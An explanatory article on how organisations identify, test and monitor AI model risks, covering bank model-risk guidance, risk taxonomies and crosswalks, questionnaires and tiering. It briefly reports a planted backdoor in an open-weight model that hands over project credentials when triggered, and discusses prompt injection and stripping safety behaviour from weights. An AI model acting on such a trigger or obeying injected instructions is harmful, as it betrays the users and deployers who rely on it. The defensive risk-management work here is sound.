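# Model risk evaluation tools: finding which AI risks apply to a use case, testing them and monitoring them

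## What are model risk evaluation tools, and why does the use of a model matter?

Model risk evaluation tools help an organisation find out which risks an AI model carries in a particular use, test for those risks, decide whether to go ahead, and monitor them afterwards. The tools are software, usually combined with questionnaires and written procedures. For example, IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus links published lists of AI risks and helps people pick from them. Another tool, Model Risk Bench, is a set of risk definitions, tests and further-training methods that NVIDIA released on 1 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

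A *model* here means the trained AI itself, before anyone has built anything around it. Almost everyone uses a model through an *application*, which consists of the model, its instructions, its data sources, the tools it can operate, any filters on its inputs and outputs, and its users. A *use case* is a stated purpose for an application, along with its users, setting, data and the actions it may take.

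A *risk* is a possible harm, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. A *control* makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, a limit on access or a person who checks the output. *Inherent risk* is the risk before anyone applies controls, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. An organisation that deploys an application accepts the residual risk, which it can estimate only if it knows how well its controls work. Human review, for example, is a weak control if the reviewer has to approve hundreds of outputs an hour.

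### One false statement, two uses

Suppose a model writes that two common medicines are safe to take together when they are not. Someone who reads this in a summary of web search results has no particular reason to doubt it and may well act on it. The same sentence would do almost no harm if the model wrote it while helping a novelist brainstorm a plot, because the novelist wants invented material. A test that only counts false statements would give the model the same score in both cases.

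The pair of uses comes from Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, a paper from IBM Research. They argue that the use determines which risks are relevant, and therefore what an organisation should measure, mitigate and monitor. They also compare summaries of film reviews with summaries of legal contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in a hundred is false. Somebody choosing a film can accept that error rate, but a company that relies on the summaries to decide which contracts to sign probably can't, even though the rate might look respectable on a general test.

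The risks can also change when the model and its purpose stay the same. An employer might use a model to analyse videos of job interviews, and Piorkowski and colleagues point out that the risks grow if the employer then sends the analysis outside the company. More people can then see the output.

Documenting the model separately from its use also saves on testing, which is expensive. An organisation that has already measured how often a model makes things up can reuse that finding in its next project and assess only the new use and its surroundings, as long as the model has not changed.

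### The five steps

The tools support a sequence of five steps. Job titles vary, and in a small organisation one person may hold several of the roles in this table.

| Step | Who typically does it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | The business owner of the application, with the engineers building it | A description of purpose, users, setting, data and permitted actions |
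| Select the risks | Risk or compliance staff, with the business owner | A list of the risks that apply, with reasons for leaving others out |
| Test | Engineers, with a check by someone who did not build the application | Test inputs, outputs and scores, and the exact version tested |
| Decide | A named executive or a risk committee | An approval, a refusal or an approval with conditions, and the residual risk accepted |
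| Monitor | The team running the application, with risk staff | Logs, alerts, incident reports and dates of review |

Risk Atlas Nexus mostly covers the second step, and Model Risk Bench mostly covers the third. A mistake does the most damage in the first step. If the description doesn't say that an application can act on a customer's account, nobody selects the risk of a wrong action, so nobody tests for it, and the executive who signs the approval sees no sign of that risk in the results.

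Written records matter because domain experts, data scientists, engineers and outside suppliers join and leave at different stages. Piorkowski and colleagues note that any one of these people is unlikely to know enough about the whole system. They propose that the people who know each part best assess its risks as soon as that part is ready, while they still remember the choices they made.

### The origin in bank supervision

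Banks had a similar routine before chatbots became a concern. They rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value assets and work out how much capital to hold. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on what can go wrong with these models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, uses "model" in a narrower sense, to mean a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates.

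The agencies said that model risk arises mainly when a model is wrong or when a bank misuses it. They warned that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk when a bank uses it outside the setting its designers intended. That can happen on purpose, when a bank applies an old model to a new product, or by accident, when customers change their behaviour and the model stays the same. The argument about search summaries and novels is essentially the one the agencies made about financial models fourteen years earlier.

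SR 11-7 covered a model's whole life. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to start development with a clear statement of purpose, document the theory and data behind the model, and test it on both ordinary and extreme inputs to find where it stops working. Banks were then to validate the model by checking that it performs as expected for its intended use. The validators were generally to be people who had neither built nor used the model, had no stake in the result, and had explicit authority to challenge the developers. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

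Monitoring began when the model went into use. Banks were to rerun many of the development tests regularly, compare the model's estimates with what happened, and look into overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed the model's output. The agencies observed that a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision. They also wanted every model reviewed at least once a year.

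SR 11-7 was in force for fifteen years, until the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new, shorter guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that failing to follow it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that stem from poor model risk management. The guidance drops the yearly minimum for reviews, so how often a bank checks a model now depends on factors such as how much of its business relies on the output and what the output is used for. In 2011 the agencies described spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk, but the 2026 definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet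 arithmetic.

The agencies now put the rigour of a review above the reviewers' place on the organisation chart. This is a smaller change than it looks, because they had already told banks in 2011 to judge independence by actions and outcomes. They also kept the sentence about a sound model in the wrong use almost word for word. The term "inherent risk" can mislead anyone moving between the two fields. In SR 26-2 it means risk that comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data, not the risk before controls.

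The biggest exclusion from SR 26-2, made in a footnote, is generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence). The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies wrote that these are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Each bank is supposed to use its own risk management to determine the right controls for anything excluded. A bank whose customer chatbot uses generative AI can therefore apply the method of SR 26-2, and probably should, even though the guidance does not cover the chatbot.

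By June 2026 US bank examiners were raising AI in routine examinations and relying on existing rules for model risk, suppliers and consumer protection, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. (Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", which US federal agencies now use to mean AI in general.) The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But examiners may consider how serious and how reversible an action is, how independently the system acts and how sensitive its data are, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore pose more risk than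 a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also doubts that a single validation is enough for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, or whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

### Why general-purpose models made the job bigger

Until recently, a team built a model for one problem, such as deciding whether a bank should approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. The team gathered data for that problem and trained the model on it, so anyone who examined the model was in effect examining its use. As Piorkowski and colleagues describe, this isn't true of a general-purpose model, because the same model can answer customers, summarise contracts and write code. An organisation therefore has to assess each use of the model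 separately.

The deployer also usually knows less about the model. Most organisations obtain a general-purpose model from someone else, and the developer rarely discloses the training data. They get documentation and some public test results, which mostly measure general tendencies such as how often the model produces toxic text. Banks had a milder version of this problem with credit models bought from vendors, but they at least knew what question each model was meant to answer. A deployer of a general-purpose model also adds risks through the instructions it writes and any data it uses for *fine-tuning*, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.

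### Who supplies the controls

A company can use a *hosted* model through its provider's online service, or it can download an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter. Open-weight does not mean open source, since the developer may withhold the training data and other materials needed to rebuild the model. Cost and control over data are among the main reasons for running a model in-house, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

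Choosing between a hosted and an open-weight model changes who does the safety work. Microsoft's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper with NVIDIA on this problem, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* sets out the paper's argument. Hosted models frequently come with filters and security monitoring that the provider runs, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files. Whoever holds the files can weaken or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, adds that users can also get round built-in safeguards with crafted prompts. The deployer therefore has to supply the input filters, output checks, access limits, rate limits and human oversight.

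It also has to establish *provenance*, meaning evidence of where the model file came from and whether anyone has changed it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature that ties the file to its original publisher before testing the model's behaviour. If there is no signature, the deployer should record the file's integrity as an open risk. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Behavioural tests that didn't include the trigger would have given a tester little reason to suspect the model.

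Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that even fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact. This limits how far old findings can be reused. Piorkowski and colleagues treat a model's risks as staying with the model while their relevance changes, but this seems too strong an assumption once someone has altered the weights.

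Even so, a hosted model is not automatically the safer choice. Microsoft and NVIDIA say that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. A provider may change a hosted model without involving the customer, while a downloaded copy stays the same until its holder changes it. Paying a provider also does not generally shift responsibility. National Law Review reports that the OCC considers a bank accountable for the risks of its use of a system even when another company develops or hosts it.

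### An invented bank assistant

In an invented example, a US bank wants an assistant in its mobile app. Logged-in customers type questions in ordinary English, and the assistant answers from the bank's documents, which include fee schedules, card terms and help pages. The only action it can take is to open a dispute when a customer doesn't recognise a card payment. It looks up the customer's recent card transactions and opens the dispute once the customer has confirmed which payment is in question. Bank staff then investigate and decide the dispute. The assistant cannot issue refunds, move money or change account details, and it passes the customer to a human agent when the documents don't contain an answer. The bank has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, mainly to keep customer data in-house, so no outside provider filters the model's inputs or outputs.

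The first of the five steps should produce roughly that paragraph. "Customer service chatbot" would be accurate but nearly useless, because it mentions neither the dispute nor the access to transactions. National Law Review advises banks to write down purpose and boundaries in terms that someone can test: what the system may access or do, what needs approval, and when it must decline to answer or hand over to a person. For example, someone can test "Opens a dispute only after the customer confirms the payment", but "Handles disputes responsibly" is too vague to test.

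The description should also record what customers are likely to do with the answers. A customer who reads that a cash withdrawal abroad is free may make one. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's November framework flags false AI statements "concerning fees, rates, account status, or policies", and answering questions about fees is much of this assistant's purpose. The confirmation before a dispute belongs in the description because it is a control. If the app team later removes it to save customers a tap, the description no longer matches the application, and someone has to return to the first step.

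## Where do the lists of possible risks come from, and how are they linked?

Once the bank has described its assistant, it needs a list of things that could go wrong. It can start from *risk taxonomies*, which are organised lists of named and defined risks published by companies, universities and standards bodies. The lists overlap heavily, but their makers had different purposes and often gave different names to the same problem. A *crosswalk* is a table or graph that records which entries in different taxonomies mean the same thing or overlap.

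The lists are only a starting point. Piorkowski and colleagues credit taxonomies with collecting and defining risks well, but find that they offer little or no guidance on which risks apply to a particular use. Each entry names only a type of problem, so the bank has to judge how likely that problem is and how bad it would be for its own customers.

### Five taxonomies

IBM's AI Risk Atlas grew out of a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM Research already had toolkits for measuring problems such as unfairness in older models, but they did not cover newer problems such as hallucination (false or unsupported output) and attacks through prompts. The atlas draws on research, real incidents and expert opinion. It sorts risks by whether they arise in the model's inputs, at inference (when someone runs the model),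 in its outputs, or outside the technology, as with legal and environmental problems. Each entry has a definition, a reason for concern and, where IBM has found one, a public example.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its Generative AI Profile as a companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists only twelve risks, and some of them concern society as a whole, such as violent or hateful content becoming easier to produce and obtain. A bank can test whether its assistant writes threats, but not whether the public now has easier access to them.

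The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in 2024, gathered more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. It classified them by subject, using seven domains divided into numbered subdomains, and by cause, based on whether a human or an AI brings the risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The repository is useful for finding risks that a shorter list has missed, but it doesn't cover problems that nobody had written about.

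OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 for large language model applications. Its entries are security weaknesses, such as the disclosure of sensitive information and prompt injection, in which an application follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The Top 10 is the only one of the five lists written specifically for people who build applications. Because it is limited to ten entries, it omits some risks, and a bank that used only this list could easily overlook fairness.

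The newest is the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which has 30 risk types in five categories. Help Net Security gives the categories as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. The bank assistant could go wrong in all five. These illustrations are not the taxonomy's own entries:

- **Cybersecurity:** a customer's crafted message makes the model ignore its instructions.
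- **Data protection:** an answer reveals somebody else's card payments.
- **Content:** the assistant replies to an angry customer with abuse.
- **Human and AI interaction:** a customer trusts a wrong fee because the answer sounds confident.
- **Bias:** customers who write in non-standard English get worse answers.

The two companies keep the taxonomy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can propose changes. It does not yet cover the systems and applications built around a model, which they plan to address in later papers. That gap is serious for the bank, because opening a dispute without the customer's confirmation would be a fault of the application, and someone working from a list of model risks may not think of it. The taxonomy also has no category that obviously fits carbon emissions or lost jobs, though this may not matter to a company choosing tests for one product.

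Others have adopted the taxonomy quickly. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has aligned its Safety Index to it. Infosecurity Magazine describes the index as a leaderboard of open-weight and proprietary models. Model Risk Bench attaches tests to the same definitions. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but their adoption isn't evidence that the 30 types are the right ones.

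| Taxonomy | Size or structure | What an entry usually describes | Main gap for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Four categories, divided into dimensions such as fairness | A problem, grouped by where it originates | No likelihood or severity for a given use |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | More than 700 risks at launch, in seven domains | A risk from an earlier framework, sorted by subject and cause | Subdomains too broad to test directly |
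| NIST Generative AI Profile | Twelve risks | A broad harm or hazard, sometimes across society | Hard to pin on one application |
| OWASP Top 10 | Ten entries | A security weakness in an application | Little outside security |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy | 30 types in five categories | A risk of the model | Applications left to later papers |

### The same subject, defined four ways

Definitions of toxic content can differ widely. IBM's published demonstration of its risk database shows several of them side by side. In IBM's atlas, "toxic output" means that the model produces bullying or hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content. NIST's nearest entry covers content that incites violence or encourages self-harm or illegal acts, and how easily people can make or find it. The MIT subdomain covers users' exposure to anything from swearing to child sexual abuse material, including inflammatory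 political speech.

A fourth definition comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Its "violent crimes" entry allows a response to describe a violent crime but not to enable, encourage or endorse one.

IBM's entry concerns what a model writes, NIST's concerns what becomes available, MIT's concerns what reaches a person, and AILuminate's separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. If the bank assistant swears at a customer, the response is toxic output under IBM's definition and falls within MIT's subdomain, but it doesn't involve violent crime. A detailed plan for a robbery fails AILuminate's standard even if it is politely worded.

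Other entries differ in kind as well as in scope. Some are causes (poor training data), some are events (an attack on the model) and some are harms (people losing their jobs). One chain of events can therefore be listed as three separate risks, and an organisation that judges how risky a project is by counting entries will count it three times.

### Why anyone needs a crosswalk

One reason Bagehorn and colleagues give for linking the lists is that an organisation that has sorted all its systems under one set of definitions won't want to start again when a new set appears. Links are also needed when two organisations use different lists. If the bank's risk department uses NIST's terms and a supplier's test report uses IBM's, somebody has to work out whether the report covers what the department asked about.

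Links also let a user of one list borrow what others have attached to theirs. IBM's "toxic output" entry has no controls listed directly under it in the demonstration. But it links to NIST's entry on dangerous, violent or hateful content, which has 30 recommended actions, and to a hate speech entry from ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, which comes with a detector. (A guard model checks inputs or outputs while an application is running.)

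### How Risk Atlas Nexus stores the links

Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM now calls AI Atlas Nexus, holds all this in one structure. An *ontology* formally defines what kinds of things a database may contain and how they may relate. For example, it can specify that a risk belongs to a taxonomy, an action addresses a risk and an evaluation applies to a model. A *knowledge graph* fills in the ontology with particular risks, models and evaluations as points, and their relations as lines between them.

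IBM's ontology links taxonomies, risks and actions to AI systems, models and evaluations. In principle, a user can then start from a risk and find a test for it, or start from a test result and find the risks it relates to, but only where somebody has entered the links.

Bagehorn and colleagues wrote the ontology in LinkML, a language for defining data structures, which can export the same content in several standard formats. They store the taxonomies in plain text files that follow the ontology, and the crosswalk in separate tables that follow SSSOM, a standard for sharing mappings between vocabularies. Scripts convert those tables into LinkML data. Keeping the crosswalk separate lets people correct a link without changing the definitions it connects.

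When IBM ran the demonstration in November 2025, the database contained 556 risks. A comment in the code gives 518, presumably from an earlier run. Both totals count the same hazard once for each taxonomy that contains it, so the database has fewer distinct hazards than either number suggests. The sources include MIT, NIST, OWASP, AILuminate, Credo AI's governance framework and the categories used by Granite Guardian, IBM's own guard model.

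### One entry followed through

In an *evasion attack*, someone slightly alters the data sent to a trained model to make it give a wrong result. The standard example is an image with a few pixels changed, so that a person sees no difference but the model misidentifies the object. IBM lists the attack as an inference risk in its robustness group and describes it as "amplified by generative AI", meaning that the problem existed before generative models but they make it worse.

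Each entry in the database can have five kinds of link to other entries. The link names come from SKOS, a web standard for connecting vocabularies. The table lists the links shown for the evasion attack in IBM's demonstration, with an example of each kind from elsewhere in the database.

| Link | Meaning | For the evasion attack | An example from another entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two entries are interchangeable | None | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
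| Close | Similar enough to swap for some purposes | None | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's entry on obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Broad | The other entry is wider | NIST's "information security" | Granite Guardian's "profanity" to its general "harm" category |
| Narrow | The other entry is narrower | None | NIST's dangerous or violent content to IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | Some other connection | Five entries | IBM's "toxic output" and MIT's "exposure to toxic content" |

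The broad link means that an evasion attack is one kind of information security problem, so a bank that has tested only for evasion has covered a small part of NIST's entry. A good result on a general security test also doesn't prove much about evasion, because the test may not have included any altered inputs.

Of the five related links, one leads to an entry in Credo AI's framework and another to MIT's subdomain on security vulnerabilities and attacks. The other three lead to MIT's labels for cause, which record that a human carries out the evasion attack, that it is intentional and that it happens after deployment. These labels are accurate, but none of them is a risk. IBM's database still stores them as risks, so they count towards the 556.

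The post-deployment label links to about 40 entries in IBM's atlas, including evasion attacks, plagiarism and the effect of AI on jobs. Following links through that label would connect these three risks, even though they have in common only that they arise after deployment.

### Where the links mislead

A related link points to another entry worth checking, but a test for one entry won't necessarily work for the other. For example, Bagehorn and colleagues show that IBM's atlas links hallucination to two entries on other lists. NIST's "confabulation" is essentially the same problem under another name, so the bank could probably reuse a test. OWASP's "overreliance" is about people trusting output too readily, so the bank would have to study customers as well as the model's answers. A model that rarely makes things up might even increase overreliance by giving customers less reason to check.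 An organisation under pressure to show that it has "covered" a taxonomy has an obvious motive to overlook such differences between linked entries.

That OWASP link also shows how a crosswalk goes out of date. It refers to LLM09 in version 1.1 of the list, but in the 2025 edition LLM09 is "misinformation". If an organisation had recorded only the number, its record would now point to a different risk.

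Some of the links in IBM's demonstration are hard to defend. AILuminate's "violent crimes" is related to Granite Guardian's "groundedness", which concerns whether the documents supplied to the model support its answer. MIT's subdomain on toxic content is related to AILuminate's "intellectual property". Perhaps whoever made these links had a reason, since "related" is a loose term, but the printed entries don't give one. A smaller fault is that some pairs are linked twice. NIST's entry on dangerous content has both a close and a related link to AILuminate's "hate", and ShieldGemma's "hate speech" has two links to IBM's "toxic output", apparently under an old identifier and a new one. This would matter little to a human reader, but software that ranks risks by counting links would give those pairs extra weight.

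Following several links in a row makes the problem worse. Under SKOS, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C, but close matches can't be chained this way. For example, IBM's toxic output entry is a close match to two NIST entries, one on violent and hateful content and the other on obscene and abusive imagery. Chaining those matches would treat a call to riot as roughly equivalent to a faked nude photograph, although NIST keeps the two apart.

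### How reliable is the crosswalk?

Bagehorn and colleagues explain how the project stores its mappings but give no figure for their accuracy. A common way to check accuracy is to have two people match the same entries separately and measure how often they agree. SSSOM has fields for who made a mapping, by what method and with how much confidence, so it could hold the results of such a check. The risk entries in IBM's demonstration show only the link, without any of these details.

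The crosswalk is open-source, so anyone who spots a bad link can propose a correction. This makes it better than a private spreadsheet, though it depends on people checking the links. For now, an organisation can reasonably use the crosswalk to find entries it would otherwise have missed. Before treating a test as evidence for an entry on another list, it should read both entries' definitions, even if the crosswalk marks them as an exact match. Checking matters more when software uses the same graph to propose risks for a use automatically, as Risk Atlas Nexus can.

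### Adding the bank's own entries

No published list will contain everything the bank needs. Risk Atlas Nexus lets users add their own taxonomies, risks, mappings and actions if these follow the ontology, and Bagehorn and colleagues encourage users to contribute their additions to the project. The bank could load the Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy this way, which is newer than the November 2025 database, but someone at the bank would have to write the links for all 30 types.

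Two entries of the bank's own would be worth the effort of adding. The first is a wrong statement about a fee or card term. Such a statement isn't always a hallucination, which IBM defines as content that is inaccurate with respect to the model's training data or input. If the bank raises a fee and forgets to update the help page, the assistant will quote the old fee, which is wrong but matches its input. The bank should therefore link its entry to hallucination as related, not as a narrower case of it, and plan a separate check that the documents are current.

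The second is a dispute opened without the customer's confirmation. The nearest published entry is probably OWASP's "excessive agency", which covers applications that can do more than they should, and "related" is again the safer link. The assistant is supposed to be able to open disputes, so the fault would be opening one before the customer confirms. The bank's definition should say this, so that whoever writes the test knows to include a customer who asks about a payment but never confirms a dispute.

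## How do questionnaires and rules select the risks that apply?

The bank can't test its assistant for hundreds of risks, so it has to shorten the list. The simplest way is a questionnaire with fixed rules, which can be built in a spreadsheet. Someone who knows the application answers the questions, and the rules specify which risks to examine for particular answers.

### From answers to risks

The questions are mostly about who uses the application, what data it reads, what its outputs are for, how much it can do without a person's approval, and the setting it runs in. Questions about plain facts work best. A product manager can answer "Will customers type messages to the assistant?" and a colleague can check the answer. "Is prompt injection a concern?" is a bad question because answering it takes the expertise that the questionnaire is meant to supply.

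Each rule selects a risk when the user gives a particular answer or combination of answers. For example, a rule for disclosure of personal data might require that the application reads personal data and that someone other than the person concerned could see the output. Follow-up questions appear only after certain answers. If the application reads personal data, for instance, the user is then asked whose data it is and which kinds it includes.

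A questionnaire also needs a rule for "don't know". *AI Risk Map User Guide* (Szonyi, 2026) describes a small browser-based tool in which 30 questions switch 60 risks on or off. A risk stays on the list if the user leaves its question blank or doesn't know the answer, and comes off only after "no" or "not applicable". This is a sensible default, since an unnecessary risk wastes some time but a missing one goes untested. The user can also override the result by hand.

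The last step is to record why each risk was included or excluded. The reasons for exclusions matter more, because a reviewer can question any listed risk but may never notice a missing one. Szonyi warns that a risk excluded by mistake will be invisible in the exported results.

### The IBM Research framework

Piorkowski and colleagues set four requirements for a method of identifying risks:

1. It covers the risks from every part of the AI system, including its use and its surroundings.
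2. The use determines which of those risks are relevant.
3. It links each risk to the part of the system it comes from, and to the stage of development at which someone can identify it.
4. People who know little about AI risks can understand it.

To show how this could work, they took five risks from IBM's atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, personal information in data, and restrictions on how the model may be used. They asked five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, what conditions would make each risk worth considering. The panel named fourteen conditions, between one and five for each risk. One condition for hallucination was that people write some of the model's input, because their text may contain instructions that lead the model to state falsehoods. The team turned this condition into two questions: whether the input will include content from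 people, and whether the project will use a generative model. If both answers are yes, hallucination goes on the list.

The result was three questionnaires. A product owner or domain expert completes one about the use. A data scientist completes one about the model, using its documentation and public test results, and another about the combination of the use and the model. Many of the questions have explanatory notes.

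The worked example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected. These answers don't trigger any rules, but they help whoever reviews the list of risks later. The owner then answers that visitors will write some of the input, that some could be malicious, and that those visitors could see the model's replies. Together these answers select prompt injection as a risk.

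The data scientist next checks whether the developer screened the training data for hateful or abusive content, whether it found any, and whether it removed it. If the documentation doesn't mention screening and there are no test results, Piorkowski and colleagues would still list toxic output as a risk, but they let the organisation decide whether to do so. Since developers rarely disclose their training data, this rule will probably select toxic output for almost every general-purpose model. The data scientist also checks whether the model's terms of use permit a visitor-centre chatbot.

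Each entry on the resulting list is only a *potential risk*, and somebody still has to judge whether it is relevant. Much is left to that person's judgement, because applications that differ in important ways can get the same entry. The bank assistant can open a dispute and the visitor-centre chatbot can only reply, but the answers on prompt injection would be the same for both, so both lists would have the same entry for it. The use questionnaire has no direct question about what actions an application can take, only an open one about the model's role in a larger solution.

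The prompt injection rule also has a gap, because it depends on whether *users* might be malicious. Suppose a company builds a tool that summarises incoming email for its own staff. The company trusts its staff, so a literal reader would answer "no" and the rule would not select prompt injection. But strangers write the emails and could hide instructions in them.

The framework was a demonstration, and it leaves out risks that don't come from a part of the system, such as effects on jobs and the environment. Extending it would take a lot of work, since a list of 60 risks would need about 170 conditions at the panel's rate of nearly three per risk. Szonyi's tool uses only 30 questions because each risk depends on just one of them, but this makes its rules much cruder.

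### The questionnaires in watsonx.governance

IBM sells a similar set of questionnaires in watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI projects. Cassagnol and Hind, in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, describe three assessments that divide the work in the same way as the research framework, which Hind also helped to write:

| Assessment | Examples of risks it can identify |
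|---|---|
| Use case | Prompt injection, exposure of personal information |
| Model onboarding | Data bias, uncertain data provenance |
| Use case and model together | Hallucination, restrictions on how the model may be used |

An organisation can therefore list prompt injection before it has chosen a model, but has to wait for the model before it assesses hallucination.

According to IBM's documentation, the user completes a questionnaire about the use case, and the software uses the answers to identify potential risks. Some questions may require a comment or an attached file, and the software keeps a history of each answer. Before the use case can move to the next stage, the person responsible for each risk must either approve it or set it to "Not applicable". The instructions for this step don't call for a written reason when someone chooses "Not applicable", so an organisation that wants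 one would need its own rule.

### A rule table for the bank assistant

The bank in the invented example could start with five rules. A real table would be much longer.

| Question | Answer | Result | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will users act on what the application tells them? | Yes | Include false answers | A customer may run up a fee because of a wrong answer |
| Can it read personal data? | Yes | Include disclosure of personal data | It looks up card transactions |
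| Does it read text that outsiders write? | Yes | Include prompt injection | Customers write the messages, and merchants' names appear in the transactions |
| Could worse answers cost some groups money or service? | Yes | Include unequal treatment of customers | Some customers write non-standard English, and they need correct answers too |
| Is it meant to write code, or does any system run code that it writes? | No | Exclude harmful code generation | It replies in ordinary English and uses a fixed transaction lookup |

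The follow-up to the question about outsiders' text is whether the application can take any action after reading it. The assistant can open a dispute, so the bank links prompt injection to the entry it wrote earlier for disputes the customer hasn't confirmed. No rule is needed to select that entry, since the bank wrote it for this assistant.

Now suppose customers want to ask how much they spent on taxis in March. The fixed lookup can't answer that, so the engineers let the model write its own database queries. These queries are code that the bank's system runs, so the last answer becomes "yes". Harmful code generation joins the other four risks, because a bad query could delete records or fetch another customer's payments.

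The app would look the same to customers after this change, so the business owner who completed the questionnaire might never hear of it. The bank's procedure for releasing new versions should therefore include checking whether the answers are still correct.

### Tiering: how much scrutiny a use gets

*Tiering* sorts uses into levels and sets how much scrutiny each level receives, but it doesn't identify which risks apply. An organisation with hundreds of AI projects has to choose which ones a committee should review, and it can work out a project's tier from the answers to a few questions.

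*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's version. During the design phase, a preliminary assessment scores a product's use, capabilities and autonomy, each from MR1 to MR5 (MR is "model risk"). The highest of the three scores becomes the product's tier. This table gives some of the examples for each score and the scrutiny that each tier requires.

| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
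|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Retail, or no intended industry | Financial services, education | Healthcare, transport | Defence and security | None given |
| Capabilities | Object detection, translation | Text generation | Molecule discovery | Many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
| Autonomy | Responds to requests only | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous, with human oversight | Autonomous, without user approval |
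| Scrutiny | Engineers document test results | As for MR1 | Engineers also document mitigations, with periodic review | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

In the detailed assessment, staff specify the use, identify hazards, analyse the risk of each one, choose mitigations and evaluate the risk that remains. Staff name the particular risks only at this stage. To help teams identify hazards, NVIDIA keeps a repository of them, drawn partly from public databases of AI incidents.

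Ordinary safeguards don't lower the tier. In an example from Simkin and colleagues, the software that an automated vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has backups. But a technical restriction on use can lower the tier. An MR5 model can drop to MR4 if NVIDIA tests it under well-defined conditions and then restricts its use to those conditions. Moving a product from transport to defence raises it from MR3 to MR4, and the head of the business unit then has to approve it before release.

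On this scale the bank assistant would probably score MR2 for financial services, MR2 for text generation and MR3 as a non-deterministic agent, so its tier would be MR3. Adding an output filter would not change the tier, but removing the assistant's ability to open disputes would lower it to MR2.

But another assessor could reasonably decide that a general-purpose model has "many distinct capabilities" and put the assistant in MR4, which would require a detailed assessment and a senior manager's approval. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simplified method has reliability problems. They still think its criteria indicate risk better than the amount of computing used to train a model, a common alternative. It is odd that "no intended industry" gets the lowest score for use, because a model with no assigned purpose could end up in a hospital.

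### The EU AI Act's classes

The EU AI Act sets risk tiers in law. It bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or because its use is on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services.

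A system's purpose puts it on that list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Human involvement doesn't affect whether a purpose is listed, but it can affect NVIDIA's tier. A provider can still claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A tool that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify, but one that labels evidence as "useful" or "less useful" could not, because that is a judgement. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or behaviour, can never qualify.

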